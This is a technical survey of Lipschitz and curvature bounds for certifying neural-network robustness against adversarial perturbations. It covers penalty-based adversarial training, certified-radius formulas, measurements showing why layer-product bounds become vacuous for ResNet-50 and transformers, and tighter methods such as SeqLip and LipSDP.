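If the outputs of the ten-layer network with weight matrices of norm 2 are the scores, the bound on the loss's smoothness constant is about 1.27 million. When the cost is half the squared distance, the guarantee requires γ to exceed this bound. If γ is twice this bound and the loss gradient at some training example has length 1, the adversary can move that example by at most 0.0000008, about a five-thousandth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. With weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 4, and the same calculation allows a perturbation of up to 0.25. Even with fifty layers, the norm-1 network allows up to 0.055.

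These bounds hold at every input, but the loss is often much flatter at a particular example. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has length at most 0.0141, and the Jacobian of that gradient has norm at most 0.02. The curvature at that input is then at most 0.0141 · M + 0.02 · L². But the inner maximization moves toward inputs with a higher loss, where the network is less confident, so this smaller bound doesn't justify a smaller γ.

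### When curvature gives the larger certificate

A bound on the smoothness constant also certifies individual predictions. The certified radius is (√(s² + 2Mm) − s)/M, where m is the margin over some rival class, s is the length of the gradient of the score difference at the image, and M is the smoothness constant of that difference.

The Lipschitz certificate m/L is smaller than this whenever M < 2L(L − s)/m. With s = 2 and m = 5, the two certificates compare as follows:

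| M | Certified radius from curvature | Lipschitz bound L that gives the same radius |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 16.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 1,582 |

With a smoothness bound of a million, the curvature certificate is still better if the best available Lipschitz bound is above 1,582. The square root in the formula largely cancels the squared product in the layer-by-layer bound. Suppose the output of the ten-layer network with norm 2 is the score difference itself, and s is again 2. The curvature certificate is then larger for margins below about 4, and the Lipschitz certificate is larger for margins above that. At a margin of 1, the curvature radius is 0.0020 and the Lipschitz radius is 0.0010, so both are tiny but similar in size. The square root doesn't help penalty-based training, because γ has to exceed the smoothness constant itself.

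Entesari and colleagues also use the curvature bound to prove that an attack exists. Moving a distance r straight down the gradient reduces the margin to at most m − s · r + M · r²/2. If s² is greater than 2Mm, this bound reaches zero at r = (s − √(s² − 2Mm))/M, so some perturbation slightly longer than that must change the prediction. With s = 2, m = 5 and M = 0.3, the shortest successful perturbation is between 2.15 and 3.33 long.

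They tested this on a fully connected network that classified 56.19% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For perturbations of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14, they certified 47.16% of the images as robust and proved that no more than 49.74% were. The proofs that attacks exist added little here, because an ordinary gradient attack had already reduced accuracy to 48.46%, a tighter upper bound.

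A certificate can also use the second derivatives at the picture and bound how fast they change. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents what it describes as the first practical algorithm for such bounds, based on a composition rule one order higher. For functions of one variable, the third derivative of f(g(x)) contains f‴ times the cube of g′, so the steepness of the earlier layers is now cubed. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applies curvature bounds outside classification, bounding second and third derivatives layer by layer for networks used in control. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that a system is stable.

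### Singla and Feizi's certificates

Singla and Feizi compute their certificate by optimization instead of the closed formula. They look for the point x closest to the picture x₀ at which the score difference f is zero. This is hard to solve directly, so they choose a number η and minimize

½‖x − x₀‖² + η · f(x).

At any point where f is zero, this expression equals half the squared distance to the picture. Its minimum is therefore a lower bound on half the squared distance to the decision boundary, whatever η is. When η is small enough compared with 1/M, the distance term outweighs the curvature of f, and the problem has no false minima. Penalty-based training avoids false maxima in the same way, by setting γ above the smoothness constant of the loss. The method tries up to 30 values of η, halving the search range each time.

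With the same smoothness bound, this certificate is at least as large as the one from the closed formula, because it uses the network's actual values. If the minimum lies on the decision boundary, it is also the closest adversarial example, so the certificate can't be improved. On MNIST, this happened for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of images in networks of two, three and four layers trained for low curvature.

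Brau and colleagues point out that almost every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so a margin certificate is useful only if the network's design or training makes the certificate large. The same is true of certificates based on curvature. Singla and Feizi therefore add the smoothness bound, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the training loss. Reducing the bound by gradient descent requires the derivative of each layer's spectral norm with respect to its weight matrix. This derivative is the matrix uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that the layer stretches most and u is the direction of its image. The weights change little between training steps, so one round of power iteration per step keeps u and v up to date.

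They compared the bound with the largest second derivatives they could measure at test images, averaged over pairs of classes. The networks were fully connected, with 1,024 units per hidden layer, and were all adversarially trained on MNIST. The penalty weight was 0.01.

| Network | Measured, no penalty | Bound, no penalty | Measured, with penalty | Bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, sigmoid | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
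| 3 layers, sigmoid | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 2 layers, tanh | 13 | 108 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 layers, tanh | 134 | 17,768 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| 4 layers, tanh | 914 | 37,148,156 | 1.9 | 12.2 |

The penalty made the networks smoother and the bound much tighter. For the four-layer tanh network, it reduced the ratio of the bound to the measured curvature from about 40,000 to 6, while accuracy on unaltered images dropped by only 0.2 points, to 97.24%.

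The effect on certificates was dramatic. These are the shares of MNIST test images that the sigmoid networks classified correctly with a certified radius above 0.5:

| Layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 95.04% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

A four-layer network with a standard form of adversarial training withstood a strong attack on 96.26% of the test images. The bound could not certify any of them, so the zeros don't mean that those networks were fragile.

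At a larger radius of 1.58, the certified accuracy of softplus networks fell with depth, from 69.79% with two layers to 57.78% with three and 53.19% with four. Methods that track the range of values each unit can take reached about 45% at every depth. But with the penalty weight of 0.01 that worked for two layers, the four-layer network's certified accuracy was only 6.25%. Raising the weight sevenfold increased it to 53.19% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 97.80% to 95.60%.

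The results were much weaker on the color photographs of CIFAR-10. Fully connected sigmoid networks trained with the penalty alone classified about half the images correctly and certified between 18% and 27% at a radius of 0.5.

The figures are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. The certificates cover only the class with the second-highest score, so they don't rule out a change to some other class. The runner-up usually gave the smallest radius in the tests, but this isn't guaranteed for every image. The experiments also used 25 rounds of power iteration to compute spectral norms, and this method approaches the true norm from below.

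The formula extends to convolutions in principle, but writing each convolution as an explicit matrix is computationally impractical. Singla and Feizi later combined curvature bounds with their fast bound on convolution norms, but they reported certificates only for a network with a single convolutional layer.

### Larger networks and layers with constant 1

Entesari and colleagues' rule needs only norms, so it works for convolutional networks without building these matrices. Any tighter Lipschitz bound for a group of layers can replace the plain product in the formula, and Entesari and colleagues use one that analyzes layers together. On a six-layer MNIST network, their smoothness bound gave larger certificates than Singla and Feizi's when both used the same optimization.

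They considered two ways of using curvature in training. The first rewards a large certified radius on each correctly classified example, which is possible because the closed formula is differentiable. This takes a lot of computation on large datasets, so they instead penalize the global smoothness bound, which doesn't depend on the examples. The penalty's weight increases automatically while training accuracy is above 60% and decreases when accuracy drops below that.

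The bound is simplest when every layer of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. All the products in the unrolled formula are then at most 1, so the bound reduces to the sum of the layers' smoothness constants.

They tested three networks on CIFAR-10. The first has 0.7 million weights in six convolutional and two dense layers. The second has 4 million weights in six dense layers. The third has 1 million weights in three convolutional layers and one dense layer. All four of its layers are residual and have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. For comparison, they trained the first two networks with a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that enlarges Lipschitz certificates, and the third without a curvature penalty.

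| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Lipschitz certificates | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Dense | Ordinary | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dense | Lipschitz certificates | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
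| Dense | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Constant 1 | No penalty | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Constant 1 | Curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty beat the Lipschitz method at every radius and also gave higher ordinary accuracy. In the dense network, the curvature certificate was larger than the Lipschitz certificate for every test image, so the penalty had brought the curvature below the threshold where the two certificates are equal.

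The convolutional network lost almost 19 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. The dense network lost none, but it was much less accurate to begin with. In the network whose layers have constants of at most 1, the penalty lowered accuracy by 4 points and raised certified accuracy by between 1.6 and 5.1 points. The largest radius in the table, 108/255, is about 0.42, smaller than the 0.5 that Singla and Feizi used. The networks are also shallow and take images of 32 by 32 pixels.

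### Anchored constants

Entesari and colleagues tighten these bounds with anchored constants, which fix one of the two points in every comparison at the image being certified.

For an activation function, the anchored Lipschitz constant at a value u is the slope of the steepest line from the curve at u to any other point on the curve. For tanh at u = 2, this line touches the curve at about −0.77. The touching point has no simple formula, so it is computed numerically in advance on a grid of values and then looked up.

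Anchoring also lowers the smoothness constants of activations. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid, whose anchored constant at 5 is about 0.125, half the global value. This is still much larger than the 0.007 that applies when a unit's input always stays above 5, because an anchored constant covers perturbations of any size, including ones that move the input back to the bend in softplus near 0.

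The composition rule changes accordingly. In the split that proves the rule, x and x′ are interchangeable, so the known picture can take the place where Dg stands alone. The anchored constant of f ∘ g at x is then at most

Lip(f) · Smooth(g at x) + ‖Dg(x)‖ · Smooth(f at g(x)) · Lip(g at x).

This bound replaces the square of Lip(g) with the product of two smaller numbers, the actual spectral norm of the Jacobian at the picture and an anchored Lipschitz constant. But Lip(f) remains global, because Df is now evaluated for the altered picture, which could be anywhere.

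In the ten-layer network whose layers each have norm 2, suppose that at a given image each layer has an anchored Lipschitz constant of 1.5 and the Jacobian from the input to each layer has norm 1. Even if the layers' smoothness constants stay at 1, the bound falls from 523,776 to about 1,933. Anchoring also significantly reduced the average Lipschitz and smoothness bounds in Entesari and colleagues' tests on fully connected MNIST networks of different depths.

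An anchored constant can't replace the global one in the condition on γ. The proof that gradient ascent finds the maximum compares gradients at two points along the search, and neither has to be the original example. An anchored constant is enough for the certificate that needs no inner search, because that certificate only uses an upper bound on the loss around the original example.

The global factor for the later layers still makes the bound large for deep networks. With the same assumptions and fifty layers, anchoring lowers the smoothness bound from 6 × 10²⁹ to about 2 × 10¹⁵. At a margin of 5, this certifies a radius of less than 10⁻⁷.

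## Why the bounds become vacuous for ResNet-50

Layer-by-layer bounds can become very large in a network as deep as ResNet-50. Khromov and Singh measured how large the Lipschitz bound becomes in practice. That bound also determines the scale of a layer-by-layer smoothness bound.

### The measurements

Khromov and Singh trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs with ordinary settings, each from different random starting weights. They computed a lower and an upper bound before training, after the first epoch and then at every tenth epoch.

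The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over 200,000 training images. Each Jacobian has about 150 million entries, and using all 1.2 million training images would have taken almost as much compute at a single checkpoint as training the network. In a trained ResNet-18, sampling 200,000 images at random underestimated the largest norm by 10.5% on average. The largest norm over all training images was about 279, while the largest in each sample averaged 249.

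The upper bound was calculated by multiplying the layers' constants and adding 1 for each shortcut. The calculation used a constant of 1 for both pooling layers, although the correct values are 2 for the max pooling and 1/7 for the final average pooling. Together, these errors make the product 3.5 times what the correct values would give, so it is still an upper bound.

The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. During training, the gap between the upper and lower bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. If the lower bound is in the hundreds, as it is for ResNet-18, the upper bound must have reached about 10⁴².

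No layer has to be unusual to produce such numbers. If each of fifty layers contributes a factor of about 3.5, the product is about 10²⁷, and doubling each factor raises it to about 10⁴².

The upper bound also grew much faster than the lower one. From epoch 60 on, the upper bound rose roughly as the 7.32th power of the number of epochs and the lower bound as the 0.49th power. Between epochs 60 and 90, the upper bound therefore grew by a factor of about 19 and the lower bound by about 1.2. The fit for the upper bound uses only a few checkpoints, but a fit to more closely spaced checkpoints for one of the networks gave a similar power of 7.04. A factor of 19 is little more than one order of magnitude, so most of the upper bound's growth must have come before epoch 60.

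In a small network with one hidden layer, the two bounds grew by almost the same factor during training, 66 for the upper and 63 for the lower. The difference in ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from its depth. When training makes every layer somewhat steeper, the upper bound multiplies these increases together, but the network's actual steepness may rise much less.

### Which bound is closer to the true constant

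Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true Lipschitz constant than the upper bound is. In their main test, on the trained ResNet-18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms to make 1,000,000 mixtures. The norms at these mixtures were higher than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of two. In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations of the training images changed the largest norm by at most 6%, and sometimes lowered it.

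This evidence is weaker than it looks because neither test searched for the input where the network is steepest. The mixtures cover a tiny part of the space around the images, and the attack searched for inputs with a high loss, where the network need not be steep.

Scaman and Virmaux did search for steep inputs. They trained small ReLU networks with only two input variables, so that a fine grid could come very close to the true constant:

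| Layers | Largest norm at data points | Largest norm on the grid | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.10 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.40 | 6.51 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 19,248 |

Measuring only at the data points underestimated the true steepness by up to 41%, but the product was 5 times too large with four layers and more than 1,100 times too large with ten. Sampling can miss more when a network has more inputs. In a ten-layer convolutional network for MNIST, the largest norm at the data points was 38.3, and a randomized search found an input where it was 107.8. The true constant may be higher than that, but the product was 4.5 million.

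Khromov and Singh are therefore probably right about ResNet-50. Even if the true constant were a thousand times their lower bound, it would still be some 37 orders of magnitude below the upper bound. But a certificate needs a proven upper bound, so a probable conclusion is not enough. Exact computation can't supply that bound either. According to *ExLipBaB* (2026), which presents an exact algorithm for networks made of linear pieces, methods of this type will probably handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless they exploit the structure of convolutions.

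The lower bound shows that any valid global constant for the ResNet-18 must be at least 279, so at a margin of 5 the formula m/(√2 · L) can't certify a radius above 0.0127. ImageNet networks usually receive normalized images, in which each brightness has been divided by about 0.225. If the Jacobians were computed with respect to these normalized values, as seems likely, the largest certifiable radius on the original scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.003, less than one brightness step. The loose upper bound makes the certified radii smaller still, but even the exact global constant would give this network almost no useful certificates, because an ordinarily trained network is too steep somewhere.

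### Stretching directions that do not line up

Several effects make the product larger than the true constant. Small examples show how each one works, though Khromov and Singh don't say how much each contributes to the gap.

Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of their norms is 100. For twenty-five such pairs, or fifty layers, the true constant is still 1, while the product is 10⁵⁰.

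The product is exact only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A ReLU between the layers can do little to align these directions, because it only keeps or zeroes individual coordinates.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated the effect for an idealized network in which each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random and independent across layers. Let u be the direction of one layer's stretched output and v the direction that the next layer stretches most, both of length 1. Their overlap is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. The ReLU pattern that maximizes this overlap keeps only the positive products. In a wide layer, the products' absolute values sum to about 2/π, and the positive products contribute half of this, so the largest possible overlap is about 1/π.

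Each activation layer therefore lowers the constant by a factor of at least π compared with the product. For a plain chain with ResNet-50's 49 ReLU layers, the constant would be about 2 × 10²⁴ times smaller than the product. Trained layers are not random, and they usually stretch several directions strongly, so the reduction in a real network can be much smaller. ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, so it is not a plain chain. Still, the calculation shows that misalignment alone can make the product for a network this deep too large by up to 24 orders of magnitude, more than half of the gap of about 40 that Khromov and Singh observed.

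### ReLU units that cannot be active together

The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and two ReLU units can compute it:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| by mapping x to (x, −x), applying the ReLU, and adding the two results. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. But at most one of the two hidden units is active for any x, so the slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use this function to show the weakness of bounds that multiply layer norms.

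If each unit computed the absolute value of its input instead of ReLU, the same weights would give |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the bound of 2 would be exact. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound holds for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1, so it does not use the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1.

The error in the bound grows with depth. Taking the absolute value ten times gives the same result as taking it once, but the bound doubles each time, reaching 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

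For some functions, no choice of weights can bring the layer product down to the function's steepest slope. Huster and colleagues prove this for distances measured by the largest change to any single input. For a function of one variable, they add up all the changes in its slope and the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4. They prove that this total is at most twice the layer product, so every ReLU network that computes |x| has a product of at least 2, even though |x| is never steeper than 1. A function that turns back and forth many times has a large total even if it is never steep. Keeping the product small during training therefore limits how much the network's scores can bend, as well as how steep they can be.

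Analyzing two layers together gives the correct value for |x|, but it can still fail when certain units exclude each other. For example, the function

max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1)

is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 everywhere else. Each unit adds a slope of 1 when it is active. A method that considers every combination of active and inactive units obtains 2, because it includes the case in which both are active. That would require x to be above 1 and below −1 at once. Huster and colleagues describe a similar example. In ResNet-50, the first layer alone has 802,816 units, and ruling out all their impossible combinations is not feasible.

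### Residual shortcuts

If every branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum rule gives each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks a bound of 2, and multiplying these bounds gives 2^16 = 65,536 for all the blocks together.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling in Depth*, point out that a block reaches this bound only if the shortcut and the branch push the output in the same direction. In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. This is one reason they redesigned the residual block for certification.

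The rule can greatly overestimate the true constant. Suppose each branch rotates a vector in the plane by 90 degrees. The branch has constant 1, and its output is perpendicular to its input, so the block makes every vector √2 times as long. After 16 blocks, the vector is 256 times as long, so the true constant is 256, while the rule gives 65,536. If each branch computed −x instead, the blocks would output zero, but the rule would still give 65,536.

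Expanding (1 + b₁)(1 + b₂)…(1 + b₁₆) gives 65,536 terms, one for each route through the network, because a route can take either the shortcut or the branch at each block. The bound adds the steepness of all these routes as if none of their effects cancelled. For a simple chain of residual blocks, multiplying block by block gives the same number as adding up the routes, although Luo and colleagues recommend multiplying because adding up routes can be very loose.

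Almost all of the bound of 10²⁷ comes from the products inside the branches rather than from the 1 that each shortcut adds. If 16 equal blocks produced the whole bound, each would have a constant of about 49, and its branch about 48. Leaving out the shortcuts would lower the total by a factor of only 1.4.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization scales up channels that vary little on training images, whereas the spectral norm of a convolution depends on the input pattern it amplifies most, which may be rare in photographs.

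For example, the filter that subtracts each value from its neighbor reaches its spectral norm of 2 on a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1. Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the filter's output on real images is small. If the output's standard deviation is 0.05 and the learned scale is 1, batch normalization multiplies the channel by 20, and the two operations together have a Lipschitz constant of 40. This constant is correct, but it describes their effect on an alternating pattern that hardly occurs in the training data.

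Before training, the scales and stored variances normally all equal 1, so batch normalization leaves its input almost unchanged and the initial bound of 10²⁷ must come from the other layers. Once training begins, the stored variances adapt to the images, which may partly explain why the bound grows so much, but Khromov and Singh don't report the multipliers.

They also bound each normalization separately from the convolution before it, which loses some accuracy. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) avoids this loss in its bounds for residual blocks by rescaling each convolution before estimating its norm.

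### Inputs unlike any image

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for all inputs, including ones that no camera or attacker could produce. For example, the function 1,000 · max(0, x − 2) is zero for every brightness x between 0 and 1, but its global Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

A layer's spectral norm measures the most it can amplify any possible input, even if the earlier layers never produce most of those inputs. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) notes that the product of the layers' spectral norms doesn't depend on which ReLUs are active, so it bounds the worst case over the whole input space rather than near the data.

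*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) compares proven bounds with measured values for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two older image networks. The proven bounds were about 1,000 times as large as the largest local values found numerically, which were about 1,000 times as large as the values observed on ImageNet images. These figures are for squared distances, so each gap is a factor of about 32 in the Lipschitz constant.

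A certificate cannot close all of the second gap. An attacker can turn a photograph into something that no longer resembles one, so the certificate has to cover every input within its radius, not only natural images.

### From Lipschitz to smoothness

Standard ResNet-50 has no global smoothness constant, because its ReLUs and max pooling have kinks. The bound of 10²⁷ limits how fast its scores can change, but not how fast their gradients can change.

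A ResNet-50 with softplus activations and average pooling would have a finite smoothness constant, but there seems to be no published bound on it. The largest network for which Entesari and colleagues reported curvature-based certificates has 4 million weights, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The following estimate is unpublished and derived from the Lipschitz measurements.

Assume that the smooth network also has a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁷, and that 16 equal blocks account for all of it. Each block then has a constant q of about 48.7, and each of the three convolutions in its branch has a norm c of about 3.63. Softplus follows the first two convolutions and the addition at the end of the block. The second-order composition rule gives the smoothness bound in three steps:

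1. The branch has a smoothness constant of at most (c⁴ + c⁵)/4, or about 200.
2. The softplus after the addition contributes another q²/4, or about 593, so the whole block has a constant of at most 793.
3. Over all 16 blocks, the bound is 793 · (q¹⁵ + q¹⁶ + … + q³⁰), or about 3 × 10⁵³.

The result is about a third of the square of the Lipschitz bound. After training, the Lipschitz bound is about 10⁴², so the same calculation gives about 3 × 10⁸³.

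Penalty-based training needs the smoothness constant of the loss, which is at most √2 · M + L²/2. With M = 3 × 10⁵³ and L = 10²⁷, this bound is about 10⁵⁴. If γ is twice this bound and the loss gradient has length 1, the adversary can move an image by at most 10⁻⁵⁴. Near a brightness of 0.5, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic resolves differences of only about 10⁻¹⁶, so the computer would round the perturbation away and robust training would be the same as ordinary training.

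For margin certificates, the square root in the curvature formula offsets the squared product. At a margin of 5, the curvature bound gives a radius of a few times 10⁻²⁷, about the same as the Lipschitz bound, and both radii are too small to be useful.

These numbers indicate the scale of the problem but don't bound the smoothness of an existing network, because a ResNet-50 trained with softplus would have different weights. Its true curvature could also be far below the bound. Everything that loosens the Lipschitz product also loosens the smoothness bound, and most of these causes enter it twice. Overestimating each block's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 2 makes the q³⁰ in the largest term 2³⁰, or about a billion, times too large.

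Even a perfectly tight Lipschitz bound would not make the method useful. If a smooth network had a Lipschitz constant L of 279, which is the lower bound for ResNet-18, the term L²/2 alone would be about 39,000. With γ at twice that value and a gradient of length 1, the perturbation could be no longer than about 0.000026. The true smoothness constant of the loss might be much smaller, but this formula could not be used to prove that.

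### Self-attention

The Lipschitz product is infinite for some networks. Khromov and Singh also studied a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them with self-attention, but could report only lower bounds for it. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

Self-attention works on a list of tokens, which are vectors that represent image patches or pieces of text. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from applying softmax to products between the tokens, so the input determines both the values in the average and the weights.

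A case with three tokens, each a single number, shows why the steepness has no limit. Let the tokens be t, c and −c, and set all learned weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

(t · e^(t²) + c · e^(tc) − c · e^(−tc)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tc) + e^(−tc)).

At t = 0, all three tokens have equal weight and the average is zero. A small increase in t shifts weight from −c to c, and the farther apart these two tokens are, the more this changes the average. The slope at t = 0 is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

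Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this isn't a serious restriction in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. However, the bounds Luo and colleagues collected still grow with the size of the inputs. One of the tighter bounds for a single attention layer grows with the square of the input radius and the square root of the number of tokens. A transformer has many such layers, and their bounds multiply.

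*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes language models with 145 million weights, built and trained to have a proven Lipschitz bound. The model with the tightest weight limits had a bound of 10, but it predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. A model with looser limits matched the unconstrained model's accuracy, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴.

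## Tighter bounds and the network sizes they reach

The layer-by-layer product uses only the norm of each layer. Several methods prove much smaller Lipschitz bounds by using more information about the network, but the computation they require grows steeply with network size. ResNet-50 has 802,816 units in its first layer alone.

### Computing the exact constant is NP-hard

The difficulty appears even in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Suppose the network sums the outputs of n hidden units, and let wᵢ be the weight vector of unit i. The gradient at any input is the sum of the wᵢ of the active units. If the wᵢ are linearly independent, then for every set of units, some input activates exactly that set, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the wᵢ.

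With the two vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the possible lengths are 3.16, 2.24 and, for their sum, 3.61. The largest of these is the constant, while the product of the layers' norms is 4.51. But the number of subsets doubles with every unit, so 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. Finding the longest sum means maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be NP-hard. Scaman and Virmaux use this to prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Luo and colleagues cite a stronger result by Jordan and Dimakis, that even approximating the constant is hard if 3-SAT takes exponential time.

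These results concern the worst case, so they leave room for methods that work well on many networks.

### SeqLip: how neighboring layers line up

AutoLip, the general version of the layer product, gives a bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, which has eight layers of weights. Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip to reduce such bounds by accounting for the angle between the directions that neighboring layers stretch most.

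SeqLip writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation. It then splits each inner layer's stretch into two equal square-root factors, one for the activation layer before it and one for the activation layer after it. Each activation layer can then be treated separately, by choosing a slope between 0 and 1 for every unit to maximize the norm of the matrix that combines these slopes with the neighboring stretches and rotations. The bound is the product of these maxima.

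For ReLU layers of up to about 20 units, a computer can try every combination of active and inactive units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the true maximum wherever they could check it. This search can only underestimate the maximum, so the result is no longer a proven upper bound.

For AlexNet, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. This gave 5.45 × 10⁶, which they describe as an approximation to an upper bound. That is six to seven times smaller than AutoLip's figure but still vacuous, since at a margin of 5 it corresponds to a radius of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one six-thousandth of a brightness step in an 8-bit image.

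SeqLip's bounds also remained far above the steepest slopes found in the small trained networks with two inputs. With ten layers, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, but the steepest slope on the fine grid was 17.1. SeqLip treats each activation layer separately, so it can't tighten the bound when different layers can't all reach their worst cases at once.

### LipSDP: slope limits for all layers at once

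The function

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. As a two-layer ReLU network, it has two weight matrices of norm √2, so the product gives 2.

A short proof gives the correct value. Suppose the input changes by d, and the outputs of the two units change by a and b. The slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so a and b lie between 0 and d, and neither a(d − a) nor b(d − b) can be negative. The change in f is a − b, and

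d² − (a − b)² = (d − a − b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(d − b).

Nothing on the right is negative, so a − b is never larger in size than d.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates the search for such proofs. It assigns an unknown multiplier to each unit's slope inequality (in the example, both multipliers are 2). It then searches for the smallest L² for which some choice of multipliers proves the bound. The proof works if a certain matrix has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Minimizing L² under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist.

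In a deep network, each layer's output changes are the next layer's input changes, and the program includes the inequalities for all layers together. It can therefore rule out cases in which every layer stretches its input by the maximum amount. SeqLip also gives 1 for the two-layer example, but the difference between the methods grows with depth.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compared them on ReLU networks with random weights, five inputs and two outputs. With 10 units per layer, the bounds were:

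| Layers | Product | SeqLip | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 106 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1,530 | 91 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 12,360 | 420 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 564,727 | 2,206 | 26 |

SeqLip's exhaustive search took over ten minutes once the layers had 20 units, even with only five layers.

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) reports a much smaller gain for a trained, fully connected network that classified MNIST digits with 96.9% accuracy. The product bound was 2,042 and the tighter bound was 801. Across the pairs of test images Bose compared, the output never changed by more than 18.9 times the change in the input.

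The 18.9 that Bose treats as the network's actual Lipschitz constant is only a lower bound, and probably a weak one. For two images that are far apart, the ratio reflects the average slope along the line between them, which can be far below the steepest slope. The true constant lies between 18.9 and 801. Bose lacked the computing resources to obtain the tighter bound for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

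### The cost of the semidefinite program

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, build a related semidefinite program into training and report that its cost grows with the cube of the number of activations. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's cost as exponential in the number of layers, but their own timings look closer to cubic. With 40 units per layer, doubling the depth from 10 to 20 layers raised the time from 7 to 51 seconds.

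In the LipSDP experiments, the largest network analyzed without being split into parts had 25 layers of 60 units, and computing its bound took about seven minutes on a laptop. If the time grows with the cube of the number of units, a network with as many units as ResNet-50's first layer would take about 2,000 years on the same laptop.

There are two simple ways to reduce the computation. LipSDP can use one multiplier per layer instead of one per unit, which is faster but gives a looser bound. For a network with 20 layers of 40 units, this raised the bound from 3.2 to 10.9 and cut the time from 51 to 32 seconds. The other way is to split the network into pieces, bound each piece separately and multiply the results.

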